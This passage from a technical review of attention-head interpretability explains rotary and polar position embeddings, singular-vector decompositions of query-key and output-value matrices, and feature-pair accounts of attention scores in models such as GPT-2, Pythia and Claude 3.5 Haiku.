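k_j = \begin{pmatrix} W_{UK}\, c_j \\ R_j W_{KR}\, x_j \end{pmatrix}.
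$$

In the model that S and colleagues trained, each head has 48 unrotated and 16 rotated coordinates. They trained linear classifiers to predict which of 16 stretches of the text a token came from. In layer 12, the classifier was right 21.7% of the time from $c_j$ and 37.2% from the residual vector. This suggests that $c_j$ holds less positional information than the residual vector, but not that it discards position, as S and colleagues conclude, because 21.7% is more than three times the 6.25% expected by chance. Accuracy at identifying the token also fell, from 96.5% to 73.4%, so part of the loss probably comes from compression in general. There is no evidence yet on whether the heads use the remaining positional information.

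Gopalakrishnan and colleagues changed the score itself. Their polar coordinate embedding, PoPE, gives every coordinate of the query and key its own plane and prevents content from changing the angle:

$$
s_{ij} \propto \sum_{c=1}^{d_{head}} \mu(q_c)\, \mu(k_c) \cos(\theta_c t - \delta_c), \qquad \mu(z) = \ln(1 + e^z).
$$

Here $q_c$ and $k_c$ are single numbers, and $\delta_c$ is a learned constant that sets the favoured distance. Content determines how strongly each plane counts, but not the distance at which it peaks. The peak of the sum can still move when content gives more weight to some planes than to others. Because $\mu$ isn't linear, the score is no longer a bilinear form in the residual vectors, so there is no QK matrix to read from the weights, even at a fixed offset.

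The clearest benefit was on a task that requires finding a character in a string and then moving a given number of places left or right. Models with PoPE reached 94.82% accuracy, compared with 11.16% for models with rotary embeddings. On web text, perplexity fell from 21.55 to 21.33 for models with 124 million parameters and from 15.85 to 15.45 for models with 774 million.

It is less clear that separation explains the gain on language. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues replaced $\mu$ with a function that sets negative inputs to zero, content still couldn't change the angles, but perplexity in the smallest model went back to 21.55. The smooth $\mu$ may be easier to train. Even so, PoPE changed which planes the model used. The rotary model relied on a small set of speeds, while the PoPE model used its fast planes heavily in every layer but the first. The weak use of fast planes in models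 like Gemma may therefore arise partly because rotation ties content to angle.

### A head that matches brackets

Partial rotation lets us measure the two parts of a trained head separately. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) does this for head 1 in layer 14 of Pythia-1B, counting from zero. The head helps the model close nested brackets of four types. The correct closing bracket depends on the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. The head's queries and keys have 64 rotated and 192 unrotated coordinates.

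Ji and colleagues recomputed the attention pattern from each set of coordinates alone and checked how often the matching opening bracket got the most attention. The figures are averages over matching distances from 2 to 24 tokens.

| Coordinates used | Matching bracket gets the most attention |
|---|---|
| All 256 | 17.57% |
| 192 unrotated | 15.27% |
| 64 rotated | 0.041% |

The unrotated coordinates alone reach 87% of the full head's rate. The rotated coordinates alone do far worse than chance, which is at least 1.25% for a window of at most 80 tokens. They must consistently give other tokens higher scores, although adding them to the unrotated coordinates improves the result a little. The two contributions add in the score but not after the softmax, so these percentages aren't each part's share of the head's performance.

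In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues kept position fixed and changed the content. They replaced the key at the matching bracket with a key from the same position in another text, which had a different type of opening bracket there. Over 6,212 pairs, the average attention to that position fell from 0.1833 to 0.0632, a drop of 65.5%. Since the two keys had the same rotation, the drop must come from their content. The bracket type may not be the only cause, because the other text also had a different history of open and closed brackets. Using a key from another text with the same bracket type at that position would help to separate these effects.

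The unrotated coordinates may also carry structural information computed by earlier layers, such as how deeply a bracket is nested. Even when the head uses all its coordinates, it rarely gives the matching bracket the most attention. It still matters to the answer, since removing from its output the directions that distinguish the four closing brackets lowered the model's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points.

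## Singular vectors as candidate parts of a head

Partial rotation splits a head's score into two parts, and the architecture fixes which coordinates belong to each. The singular value decomposition (SVD) can split any head further, using only its trained weights. It writes each of the head's two products as a sum of at most $d_{head}$ rank-one pieces $\sigma_k u_k v_k^T$. On the query-key side, the score becomes

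$$
x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i^T u_k)(v_k^T x_j).
$$

Each piece pairs a direction $u_k$ in the destination's vector with a direction $v_k$ in the source's. It contributes a lot only if both vectors have a large component along their respective directions. $W_{OV}$ has its own singular values and vectors, which act on the source alone:

$$
W_{OV}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (v_k^T x_j)\, u_k.
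$$

Here each piece reads the amount of $v_k$ in the source and writes $u_k$ in proportion to it.

A matrix maps each of its eigenvectors to a multiple of itself, so eigenvectors suit heads that copy or suppress. The map from "France" to "Paris" has only zero eigenvalues, but its SVD has one piece with singular value 1, which reads "France" and writes "Paris". Likewise, the idealized induction head's $W_{QK}$ has one piece, which pairs the destination's current token with the source's previous token.

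Reversing the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves a piece unchanged. A query-key piece therefore raises the score when the components along $u_k$ and $v_k$ are both positive or both negative, so it can express two matching rules.

### Reading pieces as lists of tokens

The simplest way to interpret a direction that a head writes is to multiply it by the unembedding and list the tokens with the largest logits. In layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium, the lists for head 10 concern writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. One direction in another head has words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. The list for a head's first piece often contains only very common words. Random matrices give no such themes, so the themes reflect training. The method has worked poorly for query-key pieces, perhaps because many of them match grammatical roles that no list of tokens expresses well.

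A list of nearest tokens can also miss part of a direction's meaning. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space. If a direction stands for a red apple and the available concepts are "red" and "apple", the closest match gives only half of the meaning. They therefore wrote each singular vector as a sum of a few concepts with positive weights. For one vector, these concepts included "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases. Their method favours concepts that resemble those it has already chosen, which makes descriptions easier to read but could make a mixed direction look more uniform than it is.

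### Channels between heads

Singular directions can also show what one head passes to another. Let the earlier head's $W_{OV}$ have pieces $\sigma'_l u'_l v_l'^T$, and let the later head read what the earlier one wrote at the source. The product that connects them is

$$
W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} = \sum_{k,l} \sigma_k \sigma'_l\, (v_k^T u'_l)\; u_k v_l'^T.
$$

The overlap $v_k^T u'_l$ measures how well a direction the earlier head writes matches one the later head reads. The squared Frobenius norm of the product, which Elhage and colleagues used to measure such connections, is the sum of the squared coefficients.

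A strong connection can have little effect on a total like this. Suppose two GPT-2 small heads have 64 equal singular values each and unrelated directions. Each squared overlap is then about 1/768, and the 4,096 pairs add up to about 5.3 (in units of $\sigma^2 \sigma'^2$). Aligning one pair perfectly adds about 1, which raises the norm by less than 10%. The aligned pair would be easy to see if the pairs were examined separately.

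Franco and Crovella looked for such channels on real prompts. On the task with John and Mary, they found that the scores of GPT-2 small's heads usually have only a few large terms in the SVD basis. They used those terms to filter the heads' inputs and trace which earlier heads had influenced a score.

### Attention-causal communication

Franco and Crovella (2025) define this problem precisely in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. When a head attends to some source, they look for the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace.

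The softmax makes it hard to divide an attention weight among causes. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the same work, replace it with relative attention, which is the source's score minus the average score of the other sources:

$$
\tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1} \sum_{m \le i,\; m \ne j} s_{im}.
$$

If the head gives source $j$ more than an even share of its attention, $1/i$, then $\tilde s_{ij}$ is positive, because the average of the exponentials of several scores is never less than the exponential of their average score. A source with an above-average exponential must therefore have an above-average score. However, a source with a positive $\tilde s_{ij}$ can still get less than an even share. With scores of 1, 2 and $-5$, the first source has a relative attention of 2.5 but a weight of only 0.27, less than the even share of $1/3$.

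Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits into one term per singular piece:

$$
\tilde s_{ij} \propto \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i^T u_k)\; v_k^T \Big( x_j - \frac{1}{i-1} \sum_{m \ne j} x_m \Big).
$$

Franco and Crovella choose the smallest set of terms that adds up to at least the total. For example, if the terms are 4, 2, 0.5, $-0.3$ and $-1.2$, the total is 5 and the first two are enough. Removing them leaves $-1$, so the source can no longer receive more than an even share. They then divide the chosen terms among the earlier components whose outputs make up the residual vectors, and again keep the smallest sufficient set.

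The resulting subspaces were consistently small. The method needs only one run of the model per prompt, and the circuits it finds (sets of connected components that carry out a task) performed about as well as those from existing methods. Removing the signals it found changed the model's performance but barely changed the direction of the residual vectors. Some of these signals, which Franco and Crovella call control signals, were responsible for attention sinks.

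### Circuits for single prompts

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) makes the search more selective with a method called ACC++. The earlier version chose directions and components separately, whereas ACC++ treats each pair of a component and a singular direction as a candidate signal. It also uses the actual attention weight instead of relative attention. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on that weight, then removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. It repeats this process backwards through the model, starting from the components that directly affect the answer's logit.

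They tested three tasks: the John and Mary task, completing a date range with a later year, and choosing "he" or "she". The table shows average circuit sizes for the John and Mary task.

| Model | Components, 2025 method | Components, ACC++ | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

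Most signals used a single singular direction. To interpret them, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the texts where each signal was strongest. A judge model then decided whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is fairly lenient, since a description only has to fit the signal's own texts reliably better than random ones. The judge's median accuracy ranged from 0.70 in GPT-2 small to 0.60 in Gemma, compared with 0.76 for features from sparse autoencoders.

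The circuits also differed between prompts for the same task. In GPT-2 small they depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia they depended on smaller changes in wording. When the task was translated into other languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals between those components were often different. A circuit averaged over many prompts would hide these differences.

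Pythia and Gemma use rotary embeddings, but ACC++ still needs only one query-key matrix per head, because it moves the rotations into the token vectors. If $W_Q$ has full rank and $W_Q^+$ is its pseudoinverse, one can replace $x_i$ with

$$
x'_i = W_Q^+ R_i W_Q\, x_i,
$$

so that $W_Q x'_i = R_i W_Q x_i$, and do the same for the keys. The scores are then exact. But a fixed direction $u_k$ in the transformed vectors corresponds to a different direction in the original residual stream at each position, so the pieces are harder to interpret than in GPT-2.

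### Why features need not be singular vectors

The singular value decomposition is exact for any matrix, whether or not the singular vectors mean anything. These vectors are perpendicular by construction, and a head has at most $d_{head}$ of them on each side. The meaningful directions that a model uses, called features, need not be perpendicular, and there may be far more of them than dimensions.

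Take a head that matches two features equally, $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which are 53 degrees apart:

$$
W_{QK} = a_1 a_1^T + a_2 a_2^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

Its singular values are 1.6 and 0.4. The first singular vector points along $a_1 + a_2$ and the second along $a_1 - a_2$. The first has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each feature, so it would look like a good match for either, but the head has no part for one feature alone.

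Another difficulty arises when singular values are equal or nearly so. If two are equal, one can rotate $u_1$ and $u_2$ within their plane, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ by the same angle, without changing the sum of the two pieces. The SVD then determines the plane but not the vectors. If they are merely close, a small change to the weights can turn the vectors a long way. For example,

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
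\qquad \text{and} \qquad
\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

are almost the same matrix, but their singular vectors differ by about 32 degrees. Small gaps are likely in practice. If 64 singular values fall evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 0.6, each is only about 4% smaller than the one before. It is therefore safer to interpret a group of neighbouring singular vectors as a subspace than to name each one.

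### When the two align

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, replied to the objection about perpendicular vectors with three theorems and a toy model. Suppose a head should attend when the destination contains feature $x$ and the source contains feature $y$. Let the columns of $X$ be all the features that can occur in the destination, and those of $Y$ all the features that can occur in the source. Their first theorem gives a trained $W_{QK}$ of rank one, with singular vectors

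$$
u \propto (X X^T)^{-1} x, \qquad v \propto (Y Y^T)^{-1} y.
$$

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $X X^T$ and $Y Y^T$ are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors point exactly along $x$ and $y$. Otherwise, the inverses of these matrices tilt the singular vectors away from directions where many features cluster.

The proof takes a matrix of this form as the training target and shows that training recovers it, so the theorem is weaker than it may sound. The target is the least-squares approximation to a rule that gives this pair a score of 1 and every other pair 0. With more features than dimensions, generally no matrix can match that rule exactly.

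The second theorem allows for uneven features. Write $X X^T$ as a multiple of $I + E_X$ and $Y Y^T$ as a multiple of $I + E_Y$, and let $e_X$ and $e_Y$ be the largest singular values of $E_X$ and $E_Y$. Then

$$
\sin \angle(u, x) < \frac{\tau}{1 - \tau}, \qquad \tau = 4 e_X e_Y + 2 e_X + 2 e_Y,
$$

and the same bound holds for $v$ and $y$. The theorem requires $e_X$ and $e_Y$ to be below 0.5 and $\tau$ to be below 1. But a sine never exceeds 1, so if the two sides are equally uneven, the bound says something only when both values are below about 0.11. Using the features of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in, Franco and colleagues measured values between 10 and 55 in GPT-2 small. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about that model, though alignment could still occur there.

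With several feature pairs, the features also have to be nearly perpendicular to one another. The third theorem gives a reason they might become so. It assumes that one pair already matches a piece of $W_{QK}$ and that training penalises overlap between features. Under these assumptions, the second pair will become perpendicular to the first if it can do so without making attention less accurate. The theorem also assumes that features can move to suit one head, but in a language model many heads and MLPs use the same features and may pull them in different directions.

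The toy model trains features and a head together. In one run, it had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the head had to respond to 20 feature pairs. All 20 pairs aligned with singular vectors, strongest pairs first. The researchers had given the pairs steadily declining target scores, which kept the singular values distinct. When a head had more pairs than dimensions, the weakest pairs shared the component with the smallest singular value, but most of the other components still matched one pair each.

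They also froze the features and stretched them along a random direction until they were about as uneven as GPT-2's. The average cosine similarity between features and their best-matching singular vectors stayed above 0.75. This is only modestly better than chance, because a random direction in ten dimensions has an average similarity of about 0.6 with the closest of ten perpendicular vectors. The features of interest were perpendicular before the stretching, so the experiment didn't test features that overlap in more complicated ways.

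### Sparse scores in GPT-2 and Pythia

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested alignment indirectly. If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few pieces should account for most of the relative attention.

In Pythia-160M, on the task with John and Mary, relative attention became concentrated in fewer pieces during training. By the end, one to four pieces were typically enough to reach the total in heads known to matter for the task. Over 128 prompts, most of the relevant heads in GPT-2 small also needed only a few pieces.

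Low rank doesn't explain this concentration. The largest contributions often came from pieces with some of the smallest singular values, and the concentration disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values. The concentration therefore depends on the trained directions.

But a score can be concentrated without alignment. In the example with two features 53 degrees apart, if both tokens contain only $a_1$, the score is 1.36, and the first piece supplies 1.28 of it, or 94%. It supplies the same share if both contain only $a_2$. Franco and colleagues also acknowledge that some singular vectors may follow directions shared by many features. The rotation test can't rule this out, because a random rotation would break that relationship too.

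### Masks over singular directions

Instead of asking which pieces produce one attention score, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, asked which ones a whole task needs. They decomposed the query-key and output-value matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, along with the MLP weights, after adding an entry to each matrix for the biases. They then multiplied each singular value by a learned number $m_k$ between 0 and 1. Training kept the model's own weights fixed and minimised

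$$
\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k,
$$

where $p$ and $p_m$ are the predictions of the original and masked models. The first term keeps the predictions close, and the second pushes the masks towards zero.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70, 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
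| "He" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.86 |

The masks preserved performance on the pronoun task well and lost more on the other two, though exact match is a harsh measure for predicting years because many answers are correct. Only the masked query-key directions were removed entirely. In the output-value and MLP matrices, the masked directions still carried activations from a similar prompt with a different answer, so they continued to supply whatever the two prompts had in common. The masks therefore pick out the directions that distinguish one answer from another, and the remaining directions don't amount to a model a tenth of the size.

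The heads with the largest masks included the known name movers. In one of these, head 9.6, Ahmad and colleagues described three directions. One separates names from actions such as "went" and "gave", another responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention, and a third responds to the first token of the text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to later tokens. These descriptions come from comparing activations, and the authors acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes. The evidence is stronger for the pronoun task, where scaling a direction that favours "he" or "she" flipped the model's predictions.

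### Heads as gated channels

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, combine the two decompositions into one account of a head. For a source to influence a destination, the two tokens must activate the two sides of a query-key piece, which raises the attention score. The source must also activate a direction that $W_{OV}$ reads. Since the written directions are perpendicular, the length of what the head would write at full attention is

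$$
\| W_{OV}\, x_j \| = \sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\, (v_k^T x_j)^2}.
$$

The directions $u_k$ determine where in the residual stream the output goes, but not how large it is.

Cho and colleagues used this to explain why some words pass on more information than others. They measured a word's information by how far the word moved a model's answers to 150 questions from the average over 800 words. Famous names scored higher than pronouns, for example. In Llama 3.2-1B, words with more information tended to have larger components along the main source-side directions of both matrices. This correlation doesn't show that these directions cause the difference.

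They also automatically labelled the top three singular directions of every head in the model. In head 25 of layer 11, one query direction responds to festivals, and the paired key direction responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. The head attends from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and setting this pair's singular value to zero weakened that attention. Other directions in this head concern places, so calling it a Halloween head would be misleading.

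Many labels scored close to 1, compared with 0.143 for guessing, on a test of whether they predict where a direction is active. Cho and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that the directions are meaningful, because automatic labelling can also produce plausible descriptions of random directions. Removing a piece and checking the attention pattern is a better test, as in the pumpkin example. Choosing the top three pieces is also questionable, because pieces with small singular values can contribute a lot to attention, as they did in Pythia.

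## Explaining an attention score through pairs of features

Singular vectors are computed from a head's weights alone. Another approach starts from features found in the residual stream and calculates how much each pair of features, one at the destination and one at the source, contributes to an attention score.

### Sparse autoencoders and the expansion

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a long list of directions and rewrites each residual vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. It first computes an activation for every feature,

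$$
f_i = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x_i + b_{enc}),
$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then rebuilds the vector from the activations, which leaves an error $\varepsilon_i$:

$$
x_i = \sum_m f_{im}\, d_m + b + \varepsilon_i.
$$

Here $d_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalises both large errors and active features, so most activations are zero on any given token. One public SAE for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features for a 768-dimensional vector.

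The features come without names, so researchers usually label each one by looking at the texts where it is most active, or by having a language model do so. Liu and Deng (2026) object in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such a label describes when a feature is active, but not how it affects the model's computation.

Substituting these sums into the score gives

$$
x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} f_{im}\, f_{jn}\, w_{mn} + \dots, \qquad w_{mn} = d_m^T W_{QK}\, d_n.
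$$

Each pair of features contributes to the score the product of their two activations and a weight $w_{mn}$, which is the same on every text. The expanded QK circuit is the special case where the features are token embeddings. With rotary embeddings, $W_{QK}(t)$ replaces $W_{QK}$, so each pair has a different weight at each distance.

The dots stand for terms that involve $b$ or an error. The terms with $b$ behave like those with the average vector $\mu$ in GPT-2. The softmax cancels them when $b$ is on the source side, and they act as a general preference for certain source features when $b$ is on the destination side. The error terms remain and have no interpretation.

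Suppose a destination has the features "a name comes next", with activation 2, and "about family", with activation 1. The weights are as follows.

| Destination feature | Source "is a name" | Source "is a place" |
|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next" | 1 | $-1$ |
| "about family" | 0.5 | 0 |

The source "Sally" has an activation of 2 for "is a name" and 0 for "is a place". "Florence" has 2 and 1.

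| Pair | "Sally" | "Florence" |
|---|---|---|
| name next, name | 4 | 4 |
| name next, place | 0 | $-2$ |
| family, name | 1 | 1 |
| family, place | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 5 | 3 |

If these are the only sources, "Sally" gets 0.88 of the attention and "Florence" 0.12. The difference comes from the inhibiting pair, which adds a negative term to the score for "Florence". Without it, each would get half. The largest term in the score for "Sally" doesn't affect the split, because the score for "Florence" includes the same term.

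### Tracing attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's interpretability team used attribution graphs to show how features influence one another on a single prompt, but the graphs treated attention patterns as fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph showed that the name came from its earlier occurrence but not why any head attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains why heads attend where they do by expanding attention scores into feature pairs.

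They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. To find the heads that matter for a link between two features in neighbouring layers, they calculated each head's share of it,

$$
f_{js}\, f_{it}\, \big( d_t^T W_{OV}\, d_s \big)\, A_{ij},
$$

where $s$ is the source feature and $t$ the feature it influences at the destination. For the heads with the largest shares, they then listed the terms of the attention score by size. Having features at every layer means that no link passes through a chain of several heads. Without them, the number of possible chains would grow exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The drawback is that links now pass through MLPs, which aren't linear, so some attributions may hold only for the prompt in question.

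In the example with Aunt Sally, the important heads combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" from only the keys of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to edit roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, which evidently compensate for the loss otherwise.

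When the prompt contained "Aunt Mary Sue" instead, two pairs of features independently raised the attention score. The "Mary" feature at the destination matched the "token after Mary" feature at the source, and the "name of aunt/uncle" feature at the destination matched the same feature at the source. The cross-terms were weak, so at least two separate matching rules contributed to the score.

Multiple-choice questions depend even more on where a head attends. The heads that carried the answer's letter responded to a "correct answer" feature on the source side. Part of the response came from the constant on the destination side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Another part came from features that indicate the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Weakening the "correct answer" feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one changed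 the model's answer.

In the most surprising case, a yes-or-no question about whether bananas are yellow, some heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fit together, and others attended from "red" to "banana" because they do not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tended to be positive in the heads that detect agreement and negative in those that detect conflict, which gives some support for this account without using an SAE.

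These edits are good evidence that the listed features affect the answers on a handful of prompts, but they don't show that the lists are complete. For example, error terms hid most of how the "correct answer" features arise. The account of the head that moves "Aunt" forward to "Sally" also leaves out position. Matching first names with titles can't explain how the head would find the nearest title if there were several.

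Feature pairs can explain attention that makes no sense from the tokens alone. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The pair that contributed most to the attention score joined an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature at "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08.

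This fits a pattern Luger and colleagues found with simpler sentences: the head attends to places that don't belong with the destination. They tested 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", each with one city from elsewhere, and the country attended most to the misplaced city in 98% of them. They think this is only part of what the head does, because many of its strongest examples on ordinary text don't clearly fit the pattern.

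### Comparing matched and mismatched keys

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a method that needs no SAE but requires the researcher to choose a feature in advance. For each query $q$, it takes a key $k_+$ that matches the query on this feature and a key $k_-$ that does not, with everything else held constant as far as possible. It then averages over many examples:

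$$
\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\, k_+^T] - \mathbb{E}[q\, k_-^T].
$$

Contributions that don't depend on the match cancel out. The SVD of this $d_{head}$ by $d_{head}$ matrix gives the directions in query space and key space that carry the feature. The number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the sum of their squares estimates the feature's rank.

The researchers first tried this on a task where they knew the answer. A single head receives 16 vectors with 32 dimensions each. Every vector contains two hidden codes, of lengths $r_1$ and $r_2$, and one of ten labels. A separate vector contains the two codes from one of the 16 vectors, and the head has to attend to the matching vector and output its label. The codes are strings of $1$ and $-1$ in one version and numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution in the other.

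Suppose $B_1$ and $A_1$ are the matrices that embed the first code on the query and key sides, $z$ is the code in the query, and $z'$ is a code that differs from it. The second code cancels, which leaves

$$
\Delta C = W_Q B_1 \big( \mathbb{E}[z z^T] - \mathbb{E}[z z'^T] \big) A_1^T W_K^T.
$$

For random codes of $1$ and $-1$, the bracket is a multiple of the identity, so $\Delta C$ has rank $r_1$ if the head preserves every coordinate of the code.

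The researchers trained heads with $d_{head}$ of 8 or 16. All reached 99% accuracy except those with 8 dimensions and Gaussian codes, which reached about 85%. The method recovered both ranks as long as $r_1 + r_2$ was below $d_{head}$. With longer codes, the head stored the two codes in overlapping directions (superposition), and the estimates no longer matched the true ranks.

To test the directions themselves, they swapped the corresponding parts of two keys. Swapping the parts for both codes moved all the attention from the correct vector to the other one. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect, until the codes nearly filled the head and a swap replaced almost the entire key.

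The estimated rank depends partly on the head's internal coordinates. Changing them by an invertible matrix $A$ turns $\Delta C$ into $A\, \Delta C A^{-1}$. This preserves the exact rank but not the singular values, so the 99% threshold can produce different estimates for equivalent heads. Rotary embeddings restrict the choice of $A$ but don't remove this dependence.

### Categories and boxes in Llama

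Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct pick out the items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a mixed list. Each of five categories had a feature of rank 1, so together the features covered five dimensions of the keys. Swapping this five-dimensional part between two keys moved attention to an item of the wrong category far more than swapping a random part did. It didn't move all of the attention, so the heads must use other features too.

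They also used prompts that put nine objects in labelled boxes and ask which box holds one of them. Models can find the box through the object's place in the order or through its identity. The part for order usually had rank 2 or 3, and the part for identity had rank 9 or 10. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The researchers ran the same interventions on Qwen 3-4B but reported those results only in plots.

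The method also divides a score into parts. The researchers project the query onto the directions for order, project what is left onto those for identity, and keep the remainder $q_\perp$:

$$
q^T k_j = q_{order}^T k_j + q_{identity}^T k_j + q_\perp^T k_j.
$$

This result is for one prompt, where part of the score remains unexplained at each box. Without a reported average for either model, we can't say what share of a typical score the two features explain. If the two sets of directions overlap, the shared part also counts towards order because order comes first.

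### Turning pairs into rules

With both approaches, someone still has to interpret long lists or choose the right comparison. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to turn feature pairs in GPT-2 small into explicit rules. They trained an SAE on the output of every head and looked for the pairs of input features that activate each output feature.

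The simplest rules are skip-grams. For example, one first-layer feature becomes active when "then" follows an earlier "If". The source feature for "If" must both attract attention from "then" and raise the output feature through the value matrix.

Other rules depend on what is absent. One feature is active at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address. But "com" attends even more strongly to "twitter" (a pair weight of 0.097, compared with 0.079 for "://"). Since "twitter" contributes almost nothing to the output feature, it suppresses the feature by drawing attention away from "://". Looking only at the texts where the feature is most active would probably miss this. A third kind of rule depends on counts, such as how often "games" has appeared.

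With 24,576 input features, each head has about 604 million possible pairs. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 source features that raised it most and the 100 destination features that attended most to each source feature. They then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their estimated effect on a small set of texts.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but the rules fit less well in later layers. The test was also fairly easy. A rule only had to distinguish the texts where a feature was most active from random texts where it was inactive, and random texts are rarely similar enough to the active ones to show that a rule is too broad.

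For most features, Friedman and colleagues found at least one distractor like "twitter". Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram also contained its distractor, and inserting extra copies of the distractor weakened the output feature further. A list of skip-grams is therefore incomplete even in the first layer.

The rules also assume that the same source feature attracts attention and supplies the output. This fails if, for example, a head attends to the previous token because of its position but copies the information that the token is an adjective. A rule made of a single pair also can't express a balance between several pairs, such as a content match that counts for less at a greater distance.

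### Too many pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, but perhaps only a small fraction matter. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) tested this in three layers of GPT-2 small. Two networks, one for queries and one for keys, learn 2,400 features each and are trained to reproduce the attention pattern instead of the residual stream. A learned mask removed over 99.9% of the roughly 69 million combinations of a feature pair and an attention head, and the model's predictions stayed almost as good.

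That percentage overstates how sparse the pairs are, because 80–95% of the features had stopped activating during training. Among the features still in use, the mask removed 80–90% of the pairs. That left 25,000 to 51,000 pairs in each layer, far too many to read.

The weights $w_{mn}$ alone are not enough to find the important pairs. The features in a pair with a large weight may have tiny activations, or may never occur in the same text. Training may give unrelated features similar queries and keys if they never occur together, since the overlap does no harm.

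Weights seem to identify single features that steer attention. Liu and Deng calculated the scores between all pairs of SAE features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models and looked for features that would focus nearly all their attention on ten others. Removing such a feature changed the flagged head's attention much more than removing a comparable feature from the same layer, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161 across their tests. But they tested each feature on the text where it was most active, so the result is weak evidence of which pairs matter on ordinary text.

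Researchers can also change the model so that there is less to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further with a gate on every attention weight, penalising open gates while keeping the prediction loss near its original value. After this training, GPT-2 had 0.22% of its attention links active on 64-token texts, and OLMo-7B had 0.44% on 512-token texts. Few heads carry each link between features, so it is much easier to tell which heads' scores need explaining. However, an explanation of the retrained model may not hold for the original, which could reach the same loss in a different way.

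### Whether the features are the right units

An SAE learns directions that reconstruct the residual stream well, and these need not be the ones a head compares. Luger and colleagues studied a head that helps answer multiple-choice questions. On other texts, such as sentiment-labelling prompts and dialogues, it used entirely different features. These features were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. In a list of feature pairs, this would look like many separate rules, though the head may have one rule for finding content that an earlier layer has marked as relevant.

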